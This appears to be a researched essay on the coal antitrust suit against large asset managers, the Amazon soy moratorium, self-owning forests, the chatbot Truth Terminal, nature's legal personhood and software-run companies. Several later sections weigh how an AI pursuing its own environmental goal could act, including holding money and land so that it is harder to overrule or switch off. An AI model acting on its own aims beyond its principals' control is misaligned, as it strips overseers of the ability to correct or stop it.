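In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in federal court in Texas. Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, Vanguard Accused of Antitrust Violations by Texas* (2024) called it the highest-profile lawsuit yet against ESG investing. The states alleged that the three managers had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output, and that this had raised electricity bills. Two more states joined in January 2025.

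The theory is about common ownership, in which the same investors own large parts of competing companies. Suppose Calder Ridge and a rival each sell 20 million tonnes of coal at $100 a tonne. Each tonne costs $80 to mine, so each company earns $400 million. If Calder Ridge mines 10% less and the price rises to $102, it sells 18 million tonnes at a profit of $22 each and earns $396 million. Its rival earns $440 million. An investor with 30% of Calder Ridge alone loses $1.2 million, but an investor with 30% of both companies gains $10.8 million. Customers pay an extra $76 million for the 38 million tonnes they still buy.

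Investors who own shares in several competing coal companies can profit from a production cut that would hurt any one company acting alone. They might press for the cut to make money or to reduce coal burning, but it raises the price of coal in both cases.

The states relied mainly on two federal laws. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquiring shares, or using them by voting or otherwise, if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. It exempts investors who buy shares only for investment and do not use them to restrict competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

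The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) details the states' evidence. The three managers together owned 25–34% of seven listed coal producers, and 8% and 11% of two others. All three had joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, whose members aimed for net-zero emissions across their investments by 2050. BlackRock and State Street had also joined Climate Action 100+, an investor alliance that presses large emitters to cut their emissions, and then voted against directors of coal companies that disclosed too little about climate risk. Vanguard held talks with at least four of the companies. The states argued that a coal company can realistically cut its emissions only by mining less.

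Between 2019 and 2022, the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose by 25.5%, but the listed companies produced 19.2% less. In the southern Powder River Basin, a large coalfield mostly in Wyoming, the price rose by 21.2%. Listed companies there cut output by 18.2%, while privately owned ones, in which the asset managers held no shares, raised theirs by 6.1%.

If investor pressure caused those cuts, it reduced production far more than anything in the statistical studies of shareholder voting. But the listed and private companies being compared may also have differed in other ways, such as the age of their mines or their contracts with power stations. The result also depends on the starting year. Output fell sharply in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the managers pointed out that it rose between 2020 and 2022. The states replied that 2019 was the last normal year.

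### The defence and the August 2025 ruling

The managers called the states' legal theories "half-baked and untested", according to Reuters' *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit*. At a hearing in June 2025, their lawyers argued that the firms had not tried to influence coal companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, Vanguard Fight High-Stakes Texas Collusion Case* (2025). BlackRock later told the court that output had fallen because power stations had been buying less coal for years. That explanation fits the long decline of American coal better than it fits 2022, when prices were high.

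The Texas coal suit is awkward for both sides. Officials who want more coal mined must prove that climate-minded shareholders succeeded in reducing production, while fund managers who once publicised their efforts on climate change have to argue that those efforts did not reduce it.

On 1 August 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed, dismissing three of the 21 counts. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish that the managers reduced coal output. But the judge did explain that investors can violate Section 7 without controlling a company or making an agreement with anyone else. The judge cited a Supreme Court case in which DuPont's 23% stake in General Motors was enough to give it unlawful influence. As far as the judge knew, no court had decided whether common ownership of competitors could violate Section 7.

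The judge found the conspiracy claim "a close call" because the states had no direct evidence that the managers had made an agreement. The states relied instead on the managers' similar behaviour, such as BlackRock and Vanguard joining the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative on the same day, and on reasons to think it was more than coincidence. One reason was a shared moral motive to fight climate change, and the judge added that good intentions do not excuse an antitrust violation. Another was that the managers stood to gain from higher coal prices.

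In a separate claim, the states said that the managers had pressed coal companies to publish emission targets detailed enough for competitors to work out each other's future production. The judge allowed this claim to proceed too, so even a request for environmental information can create legal risk if rivals could use it to coordinate.

An agreement between Calder Ridge and its rival to mine less would almost automatically be illegal. The judge did not apply that rule to an agreement between their investors, which courts have little experience judging, so the states must prove actual or likely harm to competition. Ordinary discussions about how a board supervises a company remain lawful, as the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which both supported the states, accepted. BlackRock said the case rested on an "absurd theory", according to ESG Today's *Texas Judge Greenlights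 Multi-State Lawsuit Accusing BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street*.

### Vanguard's settlement and the retreat from climate alliances

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. The payment is small for a firm that manages trillions of dollars, but the *Settlement Agreement* (2026) also restricts how Vanguard can use its shares in American companies. For five years it may not ask a company to reduce carbon emissions, nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals or threaten to sell its shares in order to change a company's behaviour. It must vote its funds' shares solely to seek the best long-term returns for their investors. Vanguard also agreed to let investors choose among voting policies, including one of always voting with management, in funds that hold at least half of the American shares it manages.

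Vanguard said the deal reaffirmed its existing practices (Farah, 2026, *Texas reaches $30M settlement in coal suit against Vanguard*). The terms would probably still let it vote as it did at Exxon, because another investor nominated the candidates and Vanguard justified its votes as serving long-term shareholders. The terms would clearly stop Vanguard from running such a campaign itself.

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. They have asked the judge to remove claims based on electricity bills, arguing that too many other markets and companies stand between their investments and those bills. They filed their latest brief in May 2026, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. NTD's *Vanguard, World’s 2nd Largest Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States* gives a target trial date of 2028. A change of attorney general in Texas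 could affect the case before then. Nathan Johnson, who will replace Ken Paxton, intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026). If Texas withdrew, the other states could continue the case.

All three managers have withdrawn from climate alliances or reduced their role in them. Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in December 2022. In February 2024, State Street left Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock limited its membership to its international business. BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its activities days later. The lawsuit cannot explain all of these moves, because several came before it. Republican politicians had already threatened the firms with investigations and the loss of state business.

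Leaving Climate Action 100+ has not ended the managers' legal risk. The states argued that formal withdrawal does not change the threat that the managers' shareholdings pose to competition (Claims Journal, 2025). But BlackRock has largely repaired its relations with Texas, which removed it from a blacklist of companies accused of boycotting fossil fuels. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes BlackRock's investments in data centres and the gas plants that power them, and a $30 million gift to train 12,000 Texans in electrical trades.

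S&P Global (2025) reported that the suit could also lead to significant divestment from listed American coal companies, and the states had asked for an order that might force the managers to sell shares. An AI with an environmental goal would have little reason to welcome this, because the new owners would probably be less willing to vote against the companies' directors, even if divestment on that scale might make capital somewhat more expensive for the companies.

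### What another owner could copy

An AI could copy Engine No. 1's method at low cost and without owning much stock. It would look for projects that damage nature and also lose money, then do the research that other shareholders had no reason to pay for. Fund managers have no financial reason to oppose Calder Ridge's planned mine, which has an expected return of 8%, above the 6% that investors require. If coal prices fell and the expected return dropped to 5%, the AI could show them that cancelling the mine would make them richer, and it might win with a stake far below 1%.

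The method cannot stop the projects that matter most to such an AI, those that are both profitable and destructive. Some unprofitable projects would have ended even without a campaign. Exxon is also a single case, famous because the challenger won. The company had performed badly for ten years, and the vote came just after oil prices collapsed. Engine No. 1's success there is weak evidence of how often a similar campaign would succeed at a company with satisfied shareholders.

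An AI that wanted less coal mined regardless of profit would cause the least leakage by getting every producer to cut output at once, but an industry-wide cut is also the most likely to raise prices and break antitrust law. Section 7 covers a single investor with influential stakes in several competitors, so the AI could break the law even if it acted alone. Closing one company that it owned outright would carry less legal risk but cause more leakage.

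Spreading the votes across several fund managers might not help either. If BlackRock and State Street both used copies of one AI to decide their votes, the copies would tend to vote alike and for the same moral reason. The judge in Texas treated similar conduct and a shared moral motive as evidence of an agreement. It is unclear whether that reasoning applies to software, and the states have yet to prove their case even against human managers. The antitrust risk extends beyond investors, since Brazil's competition authority has investigated soy traders for jointly refusing to buy from newly cleared land.

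## The Amazon soy moratorium as a case of supply chain control

The Brazilian investigation concerned the Amazon soy moratorium, a pact under which traders refused to buy soy grown on recently cleared rainforest. The pact lasted almost 20 years and is among the best-studied corporate attempts to protect nature through a supply chain. It was meant to keep the soy industry off newly cleared land, not to shrink it.

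*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon came directly from forest before the moratorium. In 2006 Greenpeace linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing, and large European customers came close to a boycott. That July, two associations whose members bought about 90% of the region's soy announced a two-year ban on soy from newly cleared land. They renewed it repeatedly and made it indefinite in 2016. The parties later moved the cut-off date for clearing from July 2006 to July 2008 to match Brazil's revised Forest Code.

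A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies enforced the ban. Each year it compared satellite maps of soy fields with the government's maps of deforestation, then used a public register of rural properties to find out whose farm each field was on. Traders had to check the resulting list before buying. In the 2022/23 season the list blocked 2,000 properties, about 5% of the total, with 2,500 km² of soy between them, according to *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026).

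### Why a few buyers could bind thousands of farms

About 43,000 properties in the Amazon grow soy, but only a few dozen companies export most of it. These companies control a chokepoint, a stage that most of a product has to pass through, which gives them power over the farmers. Farmers have little reason to clear forest to grow soy that these companies won't buy.

The moratorium's power depends heavily on its members' market share. Suppose a district grows 100,000 tonnes of soy, including 20,000 from newly cleared land. If members buy half the crop, other traders can take all 20,000 tonnes and leave members more of the soy from older fields. Everyone sells as much as before, and the clearing continues. If members buy 90% of the crop, the other traders normally buy only 10,000 tonnes. Half the soy from newly cleared land then has no buyer unless those traders buy more than usual, and they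 can demand a discount for taking it.

Robert Heilmayr, who led the main study of the moratorium, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Success in the Amazon* that this near-unanimity among buyers is one of the pact's strengths. But Rajão and colleagues report that blocked farmers often sold to cooperatives or smaller traders instead, usually at lower prices. Some of that soy could still reach the pact's members, because only 45% of traders wrote the cut-off date into their contracts with indirect suppliers, according to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*.

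Indirect supply weakened a similar effort with beef more than it weakened the soy moratorium. After Brazilian meat-packers began to monitor the ranches they bought from, those ranches cleared less forest, but other ranchers passed cattle through them and overall deforestation hardly changed. Palm oil companies in Indonesia kept their promises much better. Yet *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance* found that the promises had no additional effect on deforestation, so suppliers would apparently have cleared about as little forest without them. A chokepoint in another industry may therefore achieve much less than the one in soy.

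### How much forest the pact saved

Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, but the pact was not the only cause. The government was also creating reserves, raising penalties and cutting off credit to farms that broke the law. In 2020, Heilmayr and three colleagues tried to separate these causes with a triple-differences design, which compares changes over time across two kinds of land and two regions.

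"Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation" uses a sample of about 280,000 forested points. After 2006, annual clearing in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on other land. A lower soy price could have had the same effect, so the paper makes the same comparison in the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna where farmers also grow soy but the pact did not apply. Subtracting the Cerrado's difference of 0.42 points leaves 0.56 points. The full model, with further controls, gives 0.66 ± 0.32 points, roughly the difference between losing 1.8% of the remaining forest each year and losing 1.1%. Over the pact's first decade, from 2006 to 2016, this amounts to 18,000 ± 9,000 km² of forest saved, about the size of Kuwait.

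The moratorium detectably reduced clearing only where violators could be identified, either through the working group's monitoring or through the property register. With neither, clearing fell by a statistically insignificant 0.16 percentage points. With one it fell by about 1.1 points, and with both by 1.5. Registration had no detectable effect where the moratorium didn't apply, so the government's records helped only when combined with the traders' threat to stop buying.

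Gollnow, Cammelli and colleagues (2022) give a much smaller estimate in *Gaps in adoption and implementation limit the current and potential effectiveness*. They traced traders' purchases to individual municipalities and found that the moratorium cut direct deforestation for soy by 57% where its members controlled the market. But according to the University of Cambridge, this spared only about 2,300 km² between 2006 and 2015, or 1.6% of all clearing in the Brazilian Amazon.

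The two studies measure different things. Gollnow and colleagues counted forest as lost to soy only if it became a soy field within five years of clearing, a definition given by IHU (2022). If 2,300 km² was 57% of what farmers would otherwise have cleared in this way, the total was only about 4,000 km². Heilmayr's team counted all clearing on land where soy could grow, including clearing for cattle. The pact could plausibly have reduced clearing for cattle too, because a rancher who clears forest may hope to sell the pasture to a soy farmer years later, and the pact made such land permanently ineligible.

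Most of the larger figure must therefore be forest that nobody was going to plant with soy. The larger figure is more relevant to an AI that wants the forest standing, whatever the threat to it, but is harder to attribute to the pact. Something other than the pact was reducing clearing on soy land in the Cerrado, and if that influence was stronger in the Amazon, the subtraction would not remove all of its effect. Heilmayr's team tested several government policies and still found that the pact had an effect. A study used by a farming organisation in court argued that the pact had not reduced deforestation at all, but experts interviewed for Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) pointed to flaws in its method.

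### Where the soy and the clearing went

Soy farming in the Amazon kept growing during the moratorium. Rajão and colleagues estimate that it covered 16,000 km² in 2006 and had expanded by another 60,000 km² by 2024, with only 4% of that expansion on forest. Farmers could expand because the region already had at least 97,000 km² of suitable land cleared before the cut-off, much of it pasture. This makes the pact very different from closing Calder Ridge, where the aim would be to produce less.

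Average prices also suggest that most farmers lost little. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in areas under the pact and in nearby areas outside it. But an average can hide losses on blocked farms. Two of the researchers also work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which took part in the court case to defend the pact.

Heilmayr's team also looked for leakage to other regions and found no relative increase in clearing in the parts of the Cerrado closest to the Amazon, but they could not rule out effects farther away. *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) used a model of world trade to look for those effects. In its simulation of 2011–2016, the pact spared 4,090 km² of Amazon forest, but 53% of that leaked to other parts of Brazil and about 3% abroad,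 leaving a net saving of 1,800 km² worldwide.

Much of the simulated leakage stayed within the Amazon, in municipalities where the pact's members bought too little soy to deter clearing. Little went abroad because American farmers, who compete with Brazilians to supply China, grew more soy on existing farmland. The leakage rate is close to the 56% that Prest and colleagues' average elasticities imply for oil. However, the soy figure comes from a model that assumes the pact stopped all conversion of forest to farmland wherever its members bought at least 75% of the soy.

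The Cerrado lost much native vegetation to soy in these years, whether or not the pact contributed. Seven large companies with about two-thirds of the soy market there had promised to avoid deforestation but had not applied the promise throughout their supply chains, according to Mongabay's *To be effective, zero-deforestation pledges need a critical mass, study shows* (2022). Gollnow and colleagues estimate that if the companies had applied it as effectively as in the Amazon, deforestation for soy in the Cerrado would have been 46% lower.

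### How the pact ended

Brazilian law requires farmers in the Amazon to keep 80% of their land as forest and lets them clear the rest. Under the moratorium, traders refused soy from any newly cleared land, legal or not. Growers objected that private companies, under pressure from foreign customers, were overriding a balance Brazil's legislature had struck. Rausch and colleagues estimate that the moratorium kept soy off about 7,400 km² of suitable land that owners had cleared legally. However, most clearing on soy farms was illegal. The traders' association found that 97% of the clearing on farms blocked in 2022/23 was unauthorised.

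In 2024 Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-growing state, passed a law denying tax incentives and public land to companies that avoid buying crops from recently cleared areas, as the Supreme Federal Court (STF) records in *ADI 7774 MC / MT* (2025). Other soy states passed similar laws. Justice Flávio Dino suspended Mato Grosso's law in December 2024, partly because it appeared to use taxation as a punishment, according to Toffoli in *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*. The state replied that companies remained free to join any pact and that it was only setting conditions for its own incentives. In April 2025 Dino partly lifted the suspension, allowing the tax clause to take effect from 1 January 2026, according to another judge, Fachin (2025), in *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*.

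Meanwhile, Brazil's competition regulator, CADE, was investigating whether the traders had acted as a cartel, after a national farmers' confederation complained that the pact harmed the market and consumers. CADE decided to suspend the pact but postponed the order while the Supreme Court considered the matter, according to Dialogue Earth's *Could end of soy pact lead to Amazon deforestation surge?*.

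In early January 2026, just after the tax clause took effect and before the court had ruled, the traders' association, ABIOVE, announced that it was leaving the pact. Tesco, Lidl, Aldi and other European supermarkets protested and said they would keep avoiding products linked to Amazon deforestation. In June the US Trade Representative cited Mato Grosso's law as an unfair trade advantage in a decision supporting a 25% tariff on Brazil.

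The Associated Press (2026) reported that the Supreme Court upheld both the pact and the state laws on 12 August 2026. Traders may agree not to buy soy from cleared land, and states may withhold tax benefits from traders that join such agreements. The court also ordered an end to proceedings against the pact, and CADE closed its investigation later that month, according to MLex's *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The traders did not return to the pact after the ruling. ABIOVE welcomed the decision but referred to the pact in the past tense, and Mato Grosso's growers promised to fight any successor. At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned.

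Nobody has yet measured how the end of the moratorium will affect the forest. Rausch and colleagues project an additional loss of 14,000 ± 6,700 km² over ten years. An earlier draft, *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, gives their calculation. They started with about 236,000 km² of forest on land suitable for soy, which had recently been disappearing at about 0.65% a year, and raised that rate by the 0.66 percentage points that Heilmayr's team had attributed to the moratorium. This increases the projected ten-year loss from 16,000 km² to 30,000 km².

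The projection assumes that the pact was still as effective as in its first decade and that its whole effect vanishes at once. That may be too pessimistic if European customers keep their promises and most traders keep their individual commitments. Rajão and colleagues' figure of 130,000 km² "at risk" is larger because it describes forest that would be exposed to clearing, not forest they expect to disappear. As of August 2026, Amazon deforestation was at its lowest in a decade, although a few months is too short for the effect of the pact's end to show.

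### An AI in charge of a trader's purchases

An AI that bought soy for one trader could apply a ban more faithfully than the companies that broke their promises about the Cerrado. But if the trader handled only 20% of the crop, farmers could sell to its rivals. The AI would make the most difference in districts where its employer was the main buyer, and would need other traders to agree to the ban to achieve much elsewhere. The ruling by Brazil's Supreme Court makes such an agreement safer there than it would be in the United States, judging by the American states' antitrust claims.

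An AI working for a European supermarket or importer would be further from the farms, but its demands could affect more of them. In Villoria and colleagues' model, a ban applied by every company that exports Brazilian soy to the European Union would have more than doubled the forest area the pact saved on net, to 3,980 km². This assumes that each company would apply the ban to all the soy it bought. A company could instead send soy that complied with the ban to Europe and the rest to China, which took 82% of Brazil's soy exports in 2017, compared with the EU's 9%.

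Any of these AIs would also depend on the Brazilian state for information. It could probably detect new clearings in commercial satellite images by itself. But it would have to know who was farming each field to block the right farm, and the pact relied on a government register for that. A government that opposed the ban could close the register or stop keeping it accurate.

Mato Grosso's law would apply even to an AI that acted alone, because it covers a company's own purchasing policy as well as agreements with others. Suppose the tax benefit a company loses under the law is worth 2% of the price of soy, and a trader normally earns 1%. A trader that wants profits would drop its ban on soy from deforested land. An AI that didn't need a return could keep the ban and lose 1% on every tonne, but rivals that still received the benefit could offer farmers more. As farmers switched to those rivals,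 the AI would lose the market share that gave it power over the farms.

Legislatures passed these laws in response to the moratorium even though soy farming in the Amazon more than quadrupled while it was in force. An AI that tried to shrink the industry by refusing to buy any Amazon soy would give the same legislatures a much stronger reason to act.

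## Property held for nature or by software: prototypes and the law

A trader that uses an AI to buy soy can overrule it or switch it off. The AI would be harder to stop if it owned money and land itself, or if it managed a forest that had no other owner. Artists and programmers have tried to build both arrangements on a small scale, and lawyers disagree about how far existing law would allow them.

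### A forest that sells its own timber

*terra0* (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, 2016) sets out a design for a forest that would own itself. The three worked at the Berlin University of the Arts, and their design was both an art project and a technical proposal. It relies on a smart contract, a program that holds and pays out money according to fixed rules. The program runs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls.

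The founders buy a piece of woodland and sign it over to the contract in exchange for tokens, which represent a debt the forest owes them. Twice a year, software estimates the number, age and condition of the trees from satellite images. The contract then works out how many cubic metres of wood it can sell without reducing the tree population, and sells logging licences for that amount. The buyers fell and remove the trees. The contract uses the income to buy back the founders' tokens, and once it holds them all, nobody else has a claim on the forest. Later income can pay for more land.

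Seidler and colleagues give a simple example. A hectare of middle-aged spruce costs about €10,000 and yields 10 cubic metres of wood a year, which sell for €30 each. Then

annual income = 10 × €30 = €300

time to repay the founders = €10,000/€300 ≈ 33 years.

The example ignores the rising value of the trees as they age, which makes it too pessimistic, but it also leaves out the costs of interest, taxes, satellite images and computing. If the founders charged 3% interest, the payments would take the whole €300 every year and the debt would never shrink. Even with no debts or costs, a forest that spent all its income on land would need about 23 years to double in size.

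The design might not be good for nature either. In a more advanced version, the contract would learn which trees are most profitable and grow or sell only those. A mixed wood that owned itself could then become a spruce plantation.

### The test plot in Brandenburg

The group's first large prototype was a 0.1-hectare plot with about 100 conifers, 30 km east of Berlin. According to the online publication Weird Economies, the group had free use of the land but did not own it, so it could not have signed the plot over to a contract. Its members tried counting the trees by hand and with drones before settling on satellite images, which needed the least work. They never found a way to fund the system from the wood, because satellite images were too expensive even once a year and nobody wanted to buy so little timber. By the 2016 paper's figures, a plot of that size would earn about €30 a year.

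The paper lists seven criteria for an autonomous agent and claims that the simplest version of the design meets three of them. That version would earn enough to maintain itself, adapt through feedback, and deal with people as a peer instead of a tool. More ambitious versions, which the group has not built, would also behave like simple organisms, respond to their surroundings, copy themselves and evolve.

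The Brandenburg plot failed the first criterion because it could not cover its own costs. The second claim is doubtful even in theory, since Seidler and colleagues concede that the simplest contract has hardly any feedback to rely on.

In 2018 the group moved on to smaller experiments. One was a bonsai tree in a Berlin gallery, with sensors and a smart contract that sent the gallery a little cryptocurrency whenever the tree needed water, light or trimming. Visitors to a website had donated the money.

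### Taking land out of the market

The group's latest project drops the idea of selling wood. LAS Art Foundation's *Autonomous Forest* (2025) describes two plots of mainly birch and alder at Reesdorf, south-west of Berlin, which opened to the public as an artwork in November 2025. Peaster (2025), in *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum*, explains that the forest in the 2016 design took part in markets, whereas the new project is meant to remove a forest from economic logic altogether.

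A German non-profit association owns the land. To raise money for more land, it sells digital tokens for 0.08 to 0.1 ether (a cryptocurrency) each. Each token corresponds to a cell of about 118 square metres but gives its holder no ownership of the ground. Holders who lock up their tokens, which prevents them from selling for a time, can vote in an online council. The association must carry out the council's decisions if they are lawful and fit the project's mission.

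Autonomous Forest is therefore a conservation purchase like those charities have made for decades, but with an unusual voting system. Software counts the votes and a human board acts on them. Its legal position is stronger than that of the 2016 design because German law recognises the association as an owner. An AI with a cryptocurrency wallet could perhaps buy tokens and vote, since the sale is open to anyone. It could not become an ordinary member of the association and help appoint the board, because ordinary members must formally identify themselves.

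### Truth Terminal and its money

In mid-2024, Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand researcher and performance artist, gave the chatbot Truth Terminal an account on the social network X. The BBC reported in October 2025 that the chatbot's listed aims include investing in stocks and planting "a LOT of trees". Few other AI systems have come as close to having both a fortune and a stated aim of spending some of it on nature.

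The bot's money came from gifts and publicity, not from trading. Lazar (2024) recounts in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the bot about $50,000 in bitcoin. In October 2024, after the bot posted repeatedly about a crude joke religion, an unknown person created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke. Someone offered the bot some of the coins, and it replied with its wallet address. It soon held about 1.93 million of them, worth about $1 million on paper when the price reached 52 cents.

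Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) reports that the AI endorsed the coin but did not launch it, contrary to the popular story. Blake Dodge (2025) reports in Pirate Wires that the coin's total value later reached $1.3 billion, and that promoters of other memecoins sent the bot tokens, hoping its attention would raise the tokens' price.

An AI could therefore become rich by being famous, without any skill at investing. But it might not be able to sell its coins for their quoted value, because selling a large holding usually pushes the price down. Lazar thought that by late October 2024 enough people were trading the coin for the bot to turn a good part of its holding into cash. A memecoin generates no income, so that cash would come from the next buyers.

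Truth Terminal also cannot spend anything without Ayrey. Lazar describes Ayrey as the agent's own agent, who consults the bot and then acts for it. Ayrey filters out racist posts and chooses which messages the bot answers. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he describes choosing among the model's possible continuations. Protos adds that Ayrey can change the code or shut the bot down, and argues that Andreessen really gave the money to Ayrey. In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation that lets the bot enter contracts with the help of human custodians.

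The bot's desire to spend money on trees is weak evidence of an environmental goal. Ayrey's choices shape what it posts, and Dodge reports that it also wanted money for its own data centre and for becoming "hornier". Such a list falls well short of a plan to protect forests that the bot would keep to when protecting them became expensive.

### Rivers, forests and companies with human guardians

New Zealand created a forest that owns itself two years before the terra0 paper. The Te Urewera Act 2014 turned a national park into a legal person and transferred the land to it. A board acts on its behalf, and the Tūhoe, the Māori people of the area, now appoint most of the members. A 2017 act gave similar status to the Whanganui River, which owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the state. The government appoints one of the river's two human guardians, and Māori tribes with interests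 in the river appoint the other. The river's status came from a settlement between the government and the Whanganui tribes, although Seidler and colleagues attributed it to a court ruling.

A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts and go to court without being able to think. Guardians have to decide what is in a river's interests, and they may disagree with each other or with an AI that has its own view. Personhood also doesn't cancel other people's rights. The Whanganui act, for example, left existing private property and water permits in place.

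Ecuador's 2008 constitution went further, giving nature as a whole a right to exist and to recover from damage. Anyone can ask a court to enforce these rights. In 2021 the Constitutional Court relied on them to stop mining in Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest. No one had to buy the mining rights, so helping people bring such a case could cost an AI with an environmental goal far less than buying a mining company, though the outcome would depend on judges.

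Elsewhere, such rights have not lasted. An Indian state court declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons in March 2017, but the Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July. Officials had worried that, as the rivers' guardians, they might have to pay for flood damage. Voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie legal rights in 2019. A federal judge struck the measure down a year later as too vague.

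A few companies have given nature a role without any change in the law. In 2022 Faith In Nature, a British maker of soap and shampoo, appointed nature to its board, with a human proxy to speak and vote for it. House of Hackney, a British interiors company, followed in 2023. One vote seldom changes a board's decision, and shareholders can undo the arrangement by changing the company's rules.

In 2022, the owners of Patagonia, an American clothing company worth about $3 billion, made a more lasting change by giving away all their shares. The voting shares, 2% of the total, went to a trust that protects the company's purpose. The other 98% went to a non-profit organisation that spends its dividends on the environment. The owners expected these dividends to be about $100 million a year. No private owner can now sell the company for personal profit, but people still run the trust and the non-profit,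 and the dividends depend on clothing sales.

### Whether software could run a company with no owners

In each of these cases, people act on nature's behalf. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that software could control property with no person behind it. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a common form of American business. An LLC's owners, legally termed members, run it under a contract called an operating agreement.

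In a summary of his work on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern writes that an LLC's operating agreement can make the result of a software calculation binding on the company. The members can still overrule the software by rewriting the agreement. But he argues that in many states an LLC can continue to exist after its last member has left. No member could then overrule the software, and the company could go on owning land and signing contracts as the software directed. The company would be the legal person, and the software would only control it. Häusermann calls this "de facto" legal personhood in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*.

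One objection to a permanently memberless LLC is that the statutes do not allow it. More than 20 states base their LLC laws on a model act under which a company that stays without members normally dissolves. Bayern treats dissolution as a default that an operating agreement can override. The lawyer Matthew Scherer examined the same act and several state laws and concluded that a permanently memberless company is not viable. But he agreed that software could effectively control an LLC by other means.

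Other critics predict that judges would find some way to stop software from holding property, whatever the statutes say. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) rejects three versions of this objection: that the idea lies too far outside legal experience, that judges will be afraid of robots taking over, and that the law exists to promote human rights. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

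LoPucki (2021), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern is right about the law and considers this dangerous. Companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage in crime, since there would be nobody to imprison, and they could hide that software ran them. States compete to register companies, and a company can easily move from a strict state to a lenient one, so no single government could do much about such companies.

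A memberless company would also face practical obstacles. American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it. The company could avoid needing a bank by using cryptocurrency, but land registries, courts and tax offices would still expect somebody to respond to them.

Some states have meanwhile made it easier for software to manage companies that do have members. By June 2025, Utah, Tennessee and Wyoming had laws for companies that run on smart contracts, whose members may vote with tokens instead of shares, according to *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*. The terra0 group planned to use a similar kind of company for a single tree in New York. The company's members would have handed back their shares and left it to run without people, which is close to Bayern's idea.

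### State laws against AI personhood

Other laws, some in the same states, bar AI from being a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists statutes in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee as a fourth, although The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026. Legislators in eight other states have introduced similar bills, and Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026.

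Several of these measures also exclude nature. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho's law denies personhood to environmental elements and animals, and Utah's also denies it to land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases. Voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024. Three months later, State Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against legal status for nonhuman entities, including AI, and blamed "a radical, anti-development agenda". Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the same list of 11 excluded categories from Utah. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

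In Bayern's argument, the company owns the property and the software needs no rights, so denying personhood to AI would not clearly defeat it. A bill in Ohio comes closer to defeating it. The bill would bar AI systems from decision-making roles in companies, according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), and from having legal rights as managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* (2026). Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood* reports that Missouri's bill would also cover corporate roles and property. The Ohio bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, defines AI as software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions such as learning or problem solving. It is unclear whether that would include a contract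 with fixed rules like terra0's. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it by the end of 2026.

The Ohio bill's sponsor wants courts to punish the person at fault, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Critics reply that existing law can hold the responsible people liable. The Regulatory Review's main objection is that none of the laws expires or provides for a review as the science of AI changes, and it suggests that they should expire after ten years unless legislatures renew them. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* takes no side on personhood. Some scholars think legal duties and rights would give AI agents a reason to behave safely, but personhood could also let them accumulate resources and power lawfully.

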